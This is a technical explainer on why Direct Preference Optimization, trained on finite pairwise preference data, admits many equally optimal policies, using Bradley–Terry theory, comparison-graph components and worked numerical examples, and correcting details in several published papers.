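# Why Direct Preference Optimization does not determine a unique policy from finite preference data

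## What does DPO fit, and what would it mean for its answer to be unique?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labelled to show which response is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate model to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs with an ordinary classification loss, without a scoring model or reinforcement learning. Developers of openly released models still use it. *Olmo 3* (2025) and *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) both describe a DPO stage, and the LLM-jp-4 developers use no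 reinforcement learning after pre-training.

A language model gives every possible response a probability, which is the product of the probabilities it gives to the response's tokens (words or pieces of words). The model is therefore called a policy, and π(y|x) is the probability it gives response y to prompt x. DPO measures change against a second, frozen model, the reference policy π_ref. Training usually starts from this model, which developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. In a labelled pair, the preferred response is the chosen response, y_w, and the other is the rejected response, y_l (w and l stand for winning and losing). A response that appears in no labelled pair for its prompt is an unseen response.

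### From comparisons to a reward

The usual way to turn such labels into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to the formal treatment by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. Every response has a score, here called its reward r(x,y), and the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

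P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. The Bradley–Terry model is restrictive because n responses form n(n−1)/2 pairs, each of which could have its own preference probability, but the model describes them all with n−1 free numbers. Only differences between rewards matter, so one of the n rewards is arbitrary. The model cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

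To estimate the rewards, developers use maximum likelihood: they look for the reward function under which the recorded labels are as probable as possible. That amounts to minimizing

L(r) = − average over labelled pairs of log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ).

In RLHF the function r is itself a neural network, the reward model.

### From a reward to a policy

Given a reward, the obvious next step would be to put all probability on the highest-scoring response. RLHF stops short of that, because a reward model is accurate only near the kind of text that it was trained on, and because a policy that gives one answer to everything is of little use. The objective therefore contains a penalty for leaving the reference policy. For a single prompt, the policy should maximize

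Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ_y π(y|x) log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference. It is called the "reverse" KL because it is averaged over the policy's own samples. It is zero when the policy and the reference are identical and grows as they differ more. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from the reference.

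This problem has an exact solution, and Rafailov and colleagues derive it in a few lines. Divide the objective by −β, so that the task becomes to minimize

Σ_y π(y|x) { log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] − r(x,y)/β }.

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms in braces combine into log[ π / (π_ref · exp(r/β)) ]. The denominator looks almost like a probability distribution, except that it need not sum to one. Let Z(x) be its sum,

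Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ),

which goes by the name of partition function, and divide by it to obtain a proper distribution:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x).

The quantity to minimize is now the KL divergence of π from π_r, minus log Z(x), and Z(x) does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π_r is the only optimum. A finite reward for every response therefore determines a unique policy.

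Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Let β = 1 and let the rewards be 0, ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and 0. Multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of its reward doubles B's and leaves the others unchanged, which gives weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2. The weights sum to Z = 1.3, and dividing them by Z gives the optimal policy's probabilities for A, B and C, about 0.38, 0.46 and 0.15.

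### The DPO loss

DPO runs this formula backwards. Taking logarithms in the expression for π_r and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[ π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

Any reward is thus β times the logarithm of how much its optimal policy has raised or lowered a response's probability, plus a term in Z(x). That last term would be a serious obstacle if it stayed, because computing Z(x) means summing over every possible response. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same number in both:

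r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β log[ π_r(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π_r(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ].

Here the partition function cancels. What remains is to put this difference into the maximum-likelihood loss and to treat the policy, no longer the reward, as the unknown:

L_DPO(π) = − average over labelled pairs of log σ( β { log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] } ).

The log-ratio of a response is log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). Multiplying it by β gives the implicit reward, the reward that the policy represents even though nobody trained a reward model. The margin of a pair, the expression in braces, is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. In the example above, the log-ratios of A and B are about −0.26 and 0.43. Each is lower than the true reward by log Z, which is 0.26, so the margin of 0.69 equals the reward difference.

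The cancellation reduces the compute DPO needs, and it also removes the only term in the loss that involved every response. The loss then depends on the policy only through the margins of labelled pairs, although the policy's probabilities must still sum to one.

### Two kinds of freedom

Statisticians call a model identifiable when no two settings of its unknowns predict the same data. Fang and colleagues note that the literature on Bradley–Terry often leaves the term undefined, and they define it relative to the comparisons that took place. By their definition, the model is identifiable if no two different lists of scores give the same probabilities on the compared pairs. Bradley–Terry always fails this test, because adding 10 to every score leaves the differences between scores, and so the probabilities, unchanged. The standard fix is to adopt a convention, such as requiring the scores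 to sum to zero. This works if the comparisons link all the objects together. In other words, the comparison graph, which has a point for each object and an edge for each compared pair, must be connected.

In DPO, the policy is identifiable if the data and the loss together determine it uniquely. A quantity, such as the probability of one response, is non-identifiable if two policies that both minimize the loss give it different values.

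The arbitrary constant in the rewards is harmless by this standard. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt, and they prove that equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy. In the closed form, adding f(x) to every reward multiplies each weight π_ref · exp(r/β) and Z(x) by the same factor, so the policy doesn't change. In the three-response example, raising all three rewards by 10 leaves the probabilities of A, B and C at 0.38, 0.46 and 0.15. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat ambiguity about a reward as harmless for a given use if every reward compatible with the data leads to the same result in that use. A shift that depends only on the prompt meets this criterion when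 the reward is used to compute a policy.

If only the reward of C rises, from 0 to 2.3 (the logarithm of 10), the weights become 0.5, 0.6 and 2.0, and the optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.16, 0.19 and 0.65. A judge who follows Bradley–Terry still prefers B to A two times in three, but a model with this policy answers with C most of the time instead of about once in seven. So if a dataset did not determine the reward of C, it would not determine the policy either, and users would notice the difference in what the model writes.

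Rafailov and colleagues prove in the DPO paper that, if π_ref gives every response positive probability, each equivalence class of rewards contains exactly one reward of the form β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]. The requirement that the probabilities sum to one selects this reward, much as the sum-to-zero convention selects one list of Bradley–Terry scores. The theorem therefore removes all the ambiguity due to the constant f(x). But it takes as given a class of rewards, which specifies all the reward differences between responses, and matches one policy to it. It does not establish how many classes fit a given set of labels equally well.

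### What the equivalence with RLHF assumes

Much of DPO's appeal comes from the claim that it has the same optimum as RLHF. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) distinguish the DPO loss on a finite dataset from its population form, in which two responses are drawn independently from a data distribution μ and the true preference probability replaces individual labels. They show that if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the optimal policies for the population DPO loss and the RLHF objective are identical. This is also true when Bradley–Terry is false, as long as some finite reward function minimizes the reward loss.

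The common optimum is a single policy only if the data determine the reward differences among all responses that the reference policy can produce. In the population form, this holds if μ gives positive probability to each of those responses, because every pair then occurs with its true preference probability. This is a condition on coverage, the extent to which the data distribution gives weight to the responses a policy might produce.

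Theorists often assume that the minimizer is unique. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, prove an equivalence between preference losses and regularized reward maximization, and they refer to "the global minimizer" in the singular. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) is more explicit and lists identifiability, coverage and a unique minimizer of the population loss among its regularity conditions. The assumption is legitimate there because the analysis concerns how well one can estimate a target, which requires a single target. However, theorems that assume uniqueness cannot serve as evidence that the target is unique.

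The exact correspondence between rewards and policies also assumes that the policy can set each response's probability independently, as if from a table. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) stresses that real language models have far fewer parameters than there are prompt–response combinations, so changing one probability changes others. This dependence might narrow the choice among policies, or only make one of them easier to reach. The tabular case is still the right place to begin because it separates what the labels determine from what the architecture adds.

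Real datasets look very different from the population form. For LLM-jp-4, the developers sampled four responses per prompt from the model that then served as the reference policy, and had another language model score them. They kept the best response as chosen and the worst as rejected, with up to two rejected responses in case of ties, and discarded prompts whose scores were too close together. According to *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, this left 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter version. At least one of the four samples enters no pair, so even some responses that the reference policy produced count as unseen. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) follows a similar procedure with one pair per prompt, 12,204 in all for its 8-billion-parameter model. In the preference data of *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), 95.6% of 2,243 prompts have exactly one accepted response, and most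 have two or three rejected ones.

One of the original DPO experiments used denser labelling. Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 film-review openings and labelled all six pairs among the four. This settles only the comparisons among those four responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible twenty-token responses, and a language model ordinarily gives each of them a nonzero probability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes preference datasets as covering "a minuscule portion of the prompt-response space".

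### The wider family of losses

None of this is peculiar to the logarithm of a sigmoid. Tang and colleagues treat DPO as one member of a family in which a function of a single number, here written g, acts on β times the margin:

L_g(π) = average over labelled pairs of g( β · margin ).

The function g is convex, so its graph never bends downwards, and it slopes downwards at zero, so a small positive margin gives a lower loss than a zero margin. DPO uses g(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)), which equals −log σ(t). The squared loss g(t) = (t − 1)² gives Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed as a remedy for overfitting in DPO. Their version has a target margin of 1/(2β) rather than the 1/β used here, but rescaling β removes the difference. The hinge loss g(t) = max(0, 1 − t) gives the preference part of Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC), whose original form also rewards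 the model for reproducing good answers. The choice of g determines how hard training pushes on a pair whose margin is already large, but in each case g acts on the margin of a labelled pair.

The question is whether reaching the lowest possible loss on a finite set of labelled pairs, for a given g, determines the probability that a policy gives to every response, including those that nobody compared.

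## Why do many policies reach the same minimal loss?

Take a prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C, and a reference policy that gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Let β = 1. Four judges compare A with B. Three prefer A and one prefers B, and nobody compares C with anything.

A and B have the same reference probability, so the reference cancels and the margin of A over B is d = log[π(A)/π(B)]. Each of the three labels for A contributes −log σ(d) to the loss, and the label for B contributes −log σ(−d). The average is

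L = −¾ log σ(d) − ¼ log σ(−d).

The slope of this function is σ(d) − ¾, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = ¾, which means d = ln 3 and π(A)/π(B) = 3. The lowest loss any policy can reach when the labels split three to one is therefore 0.562, the entropy of a coin that lands heads three times in four.

A policy over three responses has two free numbers, because the third probability follows from the other two. The labels fix one of them. Let m be the total probability that a policy gives to A and B. Every policy of the form

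(0.75m, 0.25m, 1 − m), with m between 0 and 1,

has the required ratio of 3, and therefore a loss of 0.562.

| Policy | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | Margin of A over B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.693 |
| m = 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.562 |
| m = 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 0.562 |

A developer would probably want the policy with m = 0.8, which keeps C at its reference probability and moves some probability from B to A. With m = 0.04, the model answers with C 24 times in 25, and the probability of A, the response most judges preferred, falls from 0.40 to 0.03.

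When their log-ratios are read as Bradley–Terry scores, the two policies make different predictions about C. With m = 0.8, the log-ratios of A, B and C are 0.41, −0.69 and 0, so a judge would prefer C to A 40% of the time. With m = 0.04, they are −2.59, −3.69 and 1.57, so a judge would prefer C to A 98.5% of the time. Both policies predict that a judge prefers A to B 75% of the time, which is the only prediction that can be tested with the labels.

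The choice of β does not rule out the second policy. In RLHF, β weights a penalty on KL divergence from the reference, but the DPO loss has no separate KL term, and β only multiplies the margin. With β = 0.1, the optimum requires 0.1 × d = ln 3, so π(A)/π(B) = 3^10 = 59,049, compared with 3 at β = 1, but the loss still does not constrain m. At β = 1, the policies with m = 0.8 and m = 0.04 have the same loss, although their reverse KL divergences from the reference are 0.10 and 1.39, respectively.

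### Adding a comparison with C

More labels on the same pair would not determine m. Four thousand labels, three thousand of them for A, lead to the same ratio.

Suppose instead that four more judges compare B with C, and three of them prefer B. The margin of B over C must then also be ln 3. The reference gives B twice the probability of C, so the optimum has π(B)/π(C) = 2 × 3 = 6. Since π(A)/π(B) = 3, the probabilities of A, B and C are in the ratio 18 : 6 : 1, and the unique optimum is 0.72, 0.24 and 0.04. If three of the four judges had preferred C, the unique optimum would have been about 0.55, 0.18 and 0.27. In both cases, the comparisons with B determine the odds between A and C, even though no judge compared A with C.

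A unique optimum can still be a poor estimate. If one of the eight labels were different, so that the judges split two to two on B and C, the optimum would give C a probability of 0.11 instead of 0.04. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) relates the error of the estimated scores to how efficiently information spreads through the comparison graph, whose points here are the responses to one prompt. In contrast, uniqueness depends only on whether a path exists between any two responses, even if its links are weak.

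### Which changes leave every margin alone

The example generalizes with a little linear algebra. For a prompt with N possible responses, write the N log-ratios in a column h. Then build a matrix Q with one column per response and one row per labelled pair. Each row has +1 in the column of the chosen response, −1 in the column of the rejected response and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying Q by h subtracts one log-ratio from another in each row, so the product Qh is the list of margins, and the loss is

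L = average over rows i of g( β (Qh)_i ),

where DPO uses g(t) = −log σ(t). With only the A–B labels, Q consists of three rows (1, −1, 0) and one row (−1, 1, 0).

If a vector u satisfies Qu = 0, adding it to h changes no margin and so does not change the loss. These vectors form the null space of Q. The product of a row of Q with u is zero exactly when u has the same value at the chosen and rejected responses of that pair. So any u in the null space has equal values at the two ends of every edge in the comparison graph, and therefore at any two responses connected by a path.

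Two responses are in the same component if labelled pairs link them, directly or through other responses. An unseen response has no edges, so it is a component by itself. The null space of Q consists of the vectors that are constant on each component, and its dimension is the number of components, K. In the example with only A–B labels, the components are {A, B} and {C}, and the vectors (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) span the null space. With the B–C labels added, there is one component, and the null space contains only the multiples of (1, 1, 1).

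Adding a constant c to every log-ratio in one component multiplies the probability of each member by e^c. The odds between members stay the same, but the component mass, the total probability that the policy gives to its members, is also multiplied by e^c. The probabilities for the prompt must still sum to one, so if one component gains mass, others have to lose it. The masses are otherwise unrestricted, because adding log(m′_k/m_k) to the log-ratios in each component k turns positive masses m₁, …, m_K into any other positive masses m′₁, …, m′_K that sum to one.

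The loss fixes everything else, provided that some policy attains the minimum. The function −log σ is strictly convex, so its value halfway between two points is always below the average of its values at those points. If two policies both had the minimal loss but different margins on some labelled pair, averaging their log-ratios would give a lower loss, which is impossible. The averaged log-ratios may give probabilities that sum to less than one, but adding the same constant to all of them corrects the sum without changing the margins. All minimizers therefore have the same margins on labelled pairs and the same odds within each component.

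This gives a formula for the whole set of minimizers. Let s_y be the Bradley–Terry score of response y, fitted to the labels within its own component k. Then a policy minimizes the DPO loss if and only if

π(y|x) = m_k · π_ref(y|x) exp(s_y/β) / Z_k,

where Z_k is the sum of π_ref · exp(s/β) over the members of component k alone, and the masses m_k are any positive numbers with sum one. Inside a component this is the closed-form solution of RLHF. For {A, B} the scores are ln 3 and 0, the weights are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and 0.4, and their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. For an unseen response the fraction equals one, and its probability is simply its free mass.

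Adding the same constant to all rewards for a prompt changes neither the Bradley–Terry likelihood nor the policy. Adding a constant to the rewards in only one of several components also leaves the likelihood unchanged, but it produces a different policy. Each class of equivalent rewards still has exactly one policy, but when K exceeds one, infinitely many classes fit the labels equally well.

### Counting the free dimensions

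K masses with a fixed sum leave K − 1 numbers free. The table counts them for a prompt with N possible responses.

| Labelled pairs for the prompt | Components | Free dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| None | N | N − 1 |
| One pair | N − 1 | N − 2 |
| Two pairs with or without a response in common | N − 2 | N − 3 |
| All six pairs among four responses | N − 3 | N − 4 |
| A chain of pairs through all N responses | 1 | 0 |

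A new pair removes one dimension if it joins two components, and none if its responses already belong to the same component. Labelling all six pairs among four responses therefore fixes no more odds than labelling a chain of three pairs, although the other three pairs make the estimates more precise. To determine the policy completely, a dataset needs at least N − 1 pairs for each prompt. No language dataset comes near that, and the 154,561 pairs used for LLM-jp-4 fix at most 154,561 odds across all prompts.

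A prompt without any labelled pairs contributes nothing to the loss, so the loss does not constrain the policy's answers to it. Nearly all the prompts that users later type have no labelled pairs. The count assumes a tabular policy, and the shared parameters of a real language model affect which policies training reaches.

Several policies can reach the same minimal loss even when every response appears in the data. Suppose four responses, A, B, C and D, each have a reference probability of 0.25, and β = 1. Judges prefer A to B three times in four and C to D three times in four, and make no other comparisons. The policies (0.60, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05) and (0.15, 0.05, 0.60, 0.20), with probabilities listed in the order A to D, both reach the minimal loss. The second makes D more probable than A, although D lost most of its comparisons and A won most of its own.

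Statisticians have long dealt with the same count in ranking problems. According to *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025), the Bradley–Terry likelihood needs one extra condition for each component of the comparison graph to make the scores unique. DPO has only one such condition per prompt, that the probabilities sum to one, so when a prompt's comparison graph has K components, DPO is K − 1 conditions short of determining a unique policy.

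Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, give a rank test that leads to the same conclusion. Their matrix has one row per item and combines the columns that generate the scores with the indicator vectors of the graph's K components. The test requires the matrix's rank to equal K plus the number of free parameters. If each of N items has its own score and the scores sum to zero, there are N − 1 free parameters, so the rank would have to be N − 1 + K. A matrix with N rows cannot have a rank above N, so K must be 1. Li and Xu also show that parameters shared between items can make a model identifiable on a disconnected graph.

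The curvature of the loss near its minimum leads to the same conclusion. The matrix of second derivatives with respect to the log-ratios is β²/n times QᵀDQ, where n is the number of labels and D is a diagonal matrix with an entry p(1 − p) for each label, where p is the label's predicted probability. In the example with A–B labels only, the matrix has eigenvalues 3/8, 0 and 0, so the loss curves upwards in one direction and is flat in two, one for each component. With the B–C labels included (three for B), the eigenvalues are 9/32, 3/32 and 0, and the remaining flat direction is the harmless one that raises all log-ratios together.

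Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, point out that QᵀQ, divided by the number of comparisons, is the Laplacian of the comparison graph. A Laplacian is a matrix that records which points of a graph are joined by edges, and it has one zero eigenvalue for each connected component. Swapping a comparison's winner and loser flips the signs in one row of Q but leaves QᵀQ unchanged. The number of free dimensions therefore depends on which pairs the judges compared, not on their verdicts.

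### More data and wider coverage

Bong and Rinaldo state that if no comparison pairs an item from one group with an item from another, no amount of data can establish the order of two items from different groups. They add that the maximum likelihood estimate then does not exist. That wording is too strong for the A–B–C example, which has more than one maximum likelihood estimate. But their main point also holds for DPO, where theorists reached it independently.

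An appendix to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) considers an infinite offline dataset whose responses come from a fixed policy. If that policy gives a response zero probability, the DPO loss does not depend on the probability the trained policy gives it, which can therefore take any value. Because the analysis assumes infinite data, sampling noise cannot explain this freedom.

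*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows how poorly a policy found by DPO can score under the RLHF objective. The proof uses three responses, only two of which have nonzero probability under the reference policy. It assumes that DPO finds a policy whose implicit reward is accurate for responses like those in the data. Some policies that meet this assumption put probability on the third response, and their value under the RLHF objective is minus infinity because the reverse KL divergence divides by a reference probability of zero. Language models ordinarily give every response some probability, so in practice the KL penalty is finite, but it can still be large. A policy that puts nearly all its probability on one response y has a reverse KL divergence close to −log π_ref(y|x), which is about 1.6 for C in the example and about 69 for a response with a reference probability of 10^(−30).

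*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the population form of the DPO problem has exactly one solution under full coverage. The proof rewrites the policy as a list of scores that sum to zero, shows that the loss is strictly convex in those scores, and translates the result back to probabilities. Full coverage means that every response in the graph has an edge to every other one, so the graph is connected (K = 1).

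Sampling responses from the reference policy does not make the minimizer unique for a finite dataset, even though that policy covers every response. The theorem applies only to the population form of the loss. When a finite sample contains fewer than N − 1 pairs for a prompt, the comparison graph for that prompt is disconnected. Every dataset that anyone could collect therefore has a very large set of minimizers.

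### The published arguments for DPO

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) first made the null-space argument in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, which presents a method for training robots and other agents. The method trains a policy on pairs of behaviour segments, each a sequence of situations and actions. DPO is the special case in which each segment is a single action and both segments start from the same situation. The researchers warn in the main text that policies with a high weight on actions outside the dataset can reach the same optimum as any other, and they prove this in an appendix.

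In a simple case, there are three actions, and judges compare only the first two. If c₁ labels favour the first and c₂ favour the second, the loss is lowest when the first action's log-probability minus the second's, times a constant that corresponds to β, equals log(c₁/c₂). When c₁ = c₂, the policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both minimise the loss, because each gives the first two actions equal probability.

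The general construction changes a minimizer's log-probabilities in two steps. The first step adds a vector u from the null space that is not zero on the compared actions. The loss stays the same, but the probabilities no longer sum to one. The second step restores the sum by adding a vector v that is zero except at one unseen action. No comparison involves that action, so v is also in the null space.

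In the A–B–C example, if the starting policy is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and u subtracts ln 20 from the log-probabilities of A and B, their probabilities become 0.03 and 0.01. C must rise to 0.96, so v adds ln 4.8, or about 1.57, at C. The result is the policy with m = 0.04. The construction works only if u does not push the total probability of the compared actions above one, a condition the appendix leaves implicit. For example, doubling the probabilities of A and B would give 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6, so C would need a negative probability.

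Hejna and colleagues introduce the construction by noting that the second-derivative matrix of their loss is positive definite only if the comparison matrix Q has full rank, which is unlikely when there are far more possible actions than comparisons. This criterion is too strict for DPO. Every row of Q sums to zero, so Q never has full column rank, but the policy is still unique if judges compare all pairs many times. Multiple policies reach the minimal loss only when the null space for some prompt has more than one dimension. Hejna and colleagues also describe the requirement that probabilities sum to one as a convex constraint. It is not convex, because averaging the log-probabilities of two different policies gives probabilities that sum to less than one. Neither error affects the construction, which produces its equal-loss policies explicitly.

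In their 2024 paper on overoptimization, Rafailov and colleagues carry the result over to language models and to the wider family of losses. They prove that infinitely many minimizers place weight on unseen responses if two conditions hold:

- The null space of Q contains a nonzero vector that is zero on all unseen responses.
- For every prompt, some response is missing from the data.

They rightly regard the condition on missing responses as trivial for language. They call the null-space condition "harder" and suggest satisfying it with conflicting preferences. In their example, one judge prefers y₁ to y₂, another prefers y₂ to y₁, and nobody compares a third response with either.

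Any dataset with at least one labelled pair satisfies the null-space condition, because the vector that equals one on every seen response and zero elsewhere is always in the null space. For example, a single label for A over B gives the row (1, −1, 0). Its product with (1, 1, 0) is 1 − 1 = 0, so (1, 1, 0) is in the null space, and it is zero on the unseen response C. A conflicting label for B over A adds the row (−1, 1, 0), which is the first row with its signs reversed, so the null space stays the same. In the original setting of Hejna and colleagues, the condition also holds when the two segments in each comparison have equal length, since each row then sums to zero.

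Conflicting labels do matter for the proof's starting point, a policy that minimizes the loss. Without them, such a policy may not exist. If all the labels on a pair favour A, the loss keeps falling as A's margin over B grows and never reaches its lower bound. A single label for B prevents this, because the loss on that label rises with the margin. Hejna and colleagues note that without conflicting labels, the log-policy at the optimum is undefined and some implicit rewards are infinite.

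The exact requirement for the Bradley–Terry model, which Bong and Rinaldo credit to Zermelo in 1929 and Lester Ford in 1957, is that however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. Fang and colleagues give the simplest violation, an item that defeats every opponent, whose estimated score then grows without bound. For DPO the requirement applies within each component, since no labelled pair connects two components. Two judges who disagree about a pair meet the requirement for that pair, but it can also be met without such disagreement. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, with one label each, every pair has a one-sided label, yet there is still a finite minimum, where all three margins are zero.

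The proposition of Rafailov and colleagues therefore becomes stronger when its conditions are stated precisely. If some policy with positive probabilities minimizes the loss, and a prompt has at least one unseen response, then for every probability strictly between 0 and 1, some minimizer gives that response that probability.

Their three-response example needs two small repairs. They list (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as minimizers, along with every other policy that gives y₁ and y₂ equal weight. Equal weight is correct only if the reference policy also gives the two responses equal probability. With one label in each direction, the optimal margin is zero, so the ratio of y₁ to y₂ must stay what it was in the reference. (The loss of Hejna and colleagues has no reference policy, so the question does not arise in their version.)

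The policy (0, 0, 1) is not itself a minimizer. Its log-ratios for y₁ and y₂ are both minus infinity, so their difference and the loss are undefined. It is a limit of minimizers, because (m/2, m/2, 1 − m) has the minimal loss of 0.693 for every positive m, however small. The zero in (0.5, 0.5, 0) does not make the loss undefined, because no labelled pair includes y₃. This distinction matters little in practice, since a language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability and can only approach either extreme. A policy with 99.9% of its probability on y₃ and the rest split equally between y₁ and y₂ is a minimizer.

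### Statements about a single pair

Other papers describe the same freedom for a single labelled pair, usually to explain why the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses often fall together during training. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call it likelihood underdetermination. Adding the same constant to log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x) does not change the DPO loss.

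They find the same insensitivity to absolute probabilities in the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model. Each labelled pair pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, with a weight of σ(−β · margin). This weight shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, regardless of the absolute probabilities. At the optimum in the A–B–C example, the three labels for A each have a weight of ¼ and the label for B has a weight of ¾ in the opposite direction, so they cancel exactly whether m is 0.04 or 0.8. Guo and colleagues trace the problem to a regularizing term that DPO evaluates only on labelled responses, and propose restoring the full term.

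Adding the same constant to the log-probabilities of A and B leaves the loss unchanged only if neither has been compared with any other response. If judges have also compared B with C, shifting only A and B changes the margin between B and C. The constant must then be added for every response in the component, meaning all the responses linked by comparisons, and any probability the component loses must go to responses outside it.

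Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, reach the pair-level result by treating DPO as a classification problem with a target probability for each label. They use a soft target, which gives the chosen response a probability of 1 − ε instead of 1 and has the same effect on the optimum as a fraction ε of conflicting labels. The optimum then imposes a single equation on two unknown probabilities,

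π(y_w|x) = η · π(y_l|x), with η = [(1 − ε)/ε]^(1/β) · π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x).

The paper's numerical example uses ε = 1/11, β = 1 and reference probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, so η = 10 × 2 = 20. The pair (0.4, 0.02) satisfies the equation, and both responses, including the rejected one, are more probable than under the reference. The paper gives (0.001, 0.0002) as a contrasting solution, but the ratio of that pair is 5. Replacing 0.0002 with 0.00005 gives the correct ratio, and both probabilities are then far below the reference.

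The two probabilities can rise only until they sum to one, at 20/21 for the chosen response and 1/21 for the rejected one, but they can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Asadi and colleagues plot the solutions as a line, with the two probabilities as the axes. For a prompt with N possible responses, each point on that line where the two probabilities sum to less than one represents many policies, because the remaining probability can be spread over the other N − 2 responses in any way. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) states that the DPO loss does not directly constrain how probability moves among other outputs.

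## What changes with one-sided labels or another preference loss?

In the A–B–C example, four judges compared A with B and one disagreed with the rest. Real datasets rarely record such disagreement. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that nearly all datasets use one rater per pair or publish only the majority verdict. Each pair then has a single label, so the recorded preference is 1 for one response and 0 for the other.

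Suppose the only label is one judge's preference for A over B. With β = 1 and the same reference policy (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the DPO loss is log(1 + e^(−d)), where d = log[π(A)/π(B)] is the margin. The loss is 0.313 at d = 1, 0.0067 at d = 5 and 0.000045 at d = 10. It approaches zero as d grows but never reaches it, so the loss has no minimizer.

Chen and colleagues show that the optimum multiplies the reference odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by [α/(1 − α)]^(1/β), where α is the share of raters who prefer the chosen response. If α = 0.8, the odds rise by a factor of 4 at β = 1 and by a factor of about a million at β = 0.1. If α = 1, the odds are infinite for every β. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing a unanimous preference with a single rater's verdict, which is a poor estimate of α.

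Azar and colleagues illustrate the danger with a pair in which judges prefer one response with probability 0.8. Three labels for this pair all agree 52% of the time, and a single label is always one-sided. When all the labels agree, the DPO optimum gives the rejected response zero probability, whatever the value of β. With a single label, there is also a one-in-five chance that the rejected response is the one most judges prefer.

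### When does a finite optimum exist?

Zermelo and Ford's condition is that no group of items may win every comparison with the rest. Bong and Rinaldo state it equivalently as a chain of wins from every item to every other item. A graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison is called strongly connected when it has all these chains. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) restates the result in those terms: a finite and unique estimate exists if and only if the graph of wins is strongly connected. Many preference datasets cannot satisfy this condition, even within a single component. If a model scores the responses and developers label pairs by score, every arrow points from a higher score to a lower one. No chain of wins then leads from the worst response to the best, even if the developers label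 every possible pair.

Human judges can produce cycles by accident. If three responses are equally good and each pair gets one label, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so there is a finite optimum one time in four. Cycles become more likely with more items. A theorem of Bong and Rinaldo implies that for 100 equally good items, with one comparison of each of the 4,950 pairs, the chance that no finite estimate exists is at most 20%. So a single label per pair can give a finite optimum, but only when comparisons are far denser than in language datasets.

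What happens when the condition fails? Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, answer this for each pair of items separately:

- If chains of wins run in both directions, the fitted probability that one beats the other lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- If a chain runs in one direction only, the fitted probability is 1 for the item at its start.
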